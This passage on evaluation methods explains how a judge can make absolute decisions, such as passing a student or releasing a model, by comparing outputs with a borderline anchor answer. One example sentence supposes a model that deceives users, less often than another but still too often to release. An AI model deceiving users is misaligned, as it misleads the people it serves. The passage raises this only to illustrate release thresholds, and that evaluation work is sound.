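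Some decisions depend on an absolute level, such as whether a student passes, whether a filter should block a reply or whether a model is safe enough to release. A model that deceives users less often than another may still be unsafe to release. Pairwise comparisons can inform these decisions if the judge compares outputs with anchor examples. An examiner might choose an answer that only just deserves a pass, have the judge compare each student's answer with it, and pass the students whose answers are at least as good. The judge then needs no level descriptions, but the examiner still has to decide what a bare pass looks like and choose a new borderline answer for each question.
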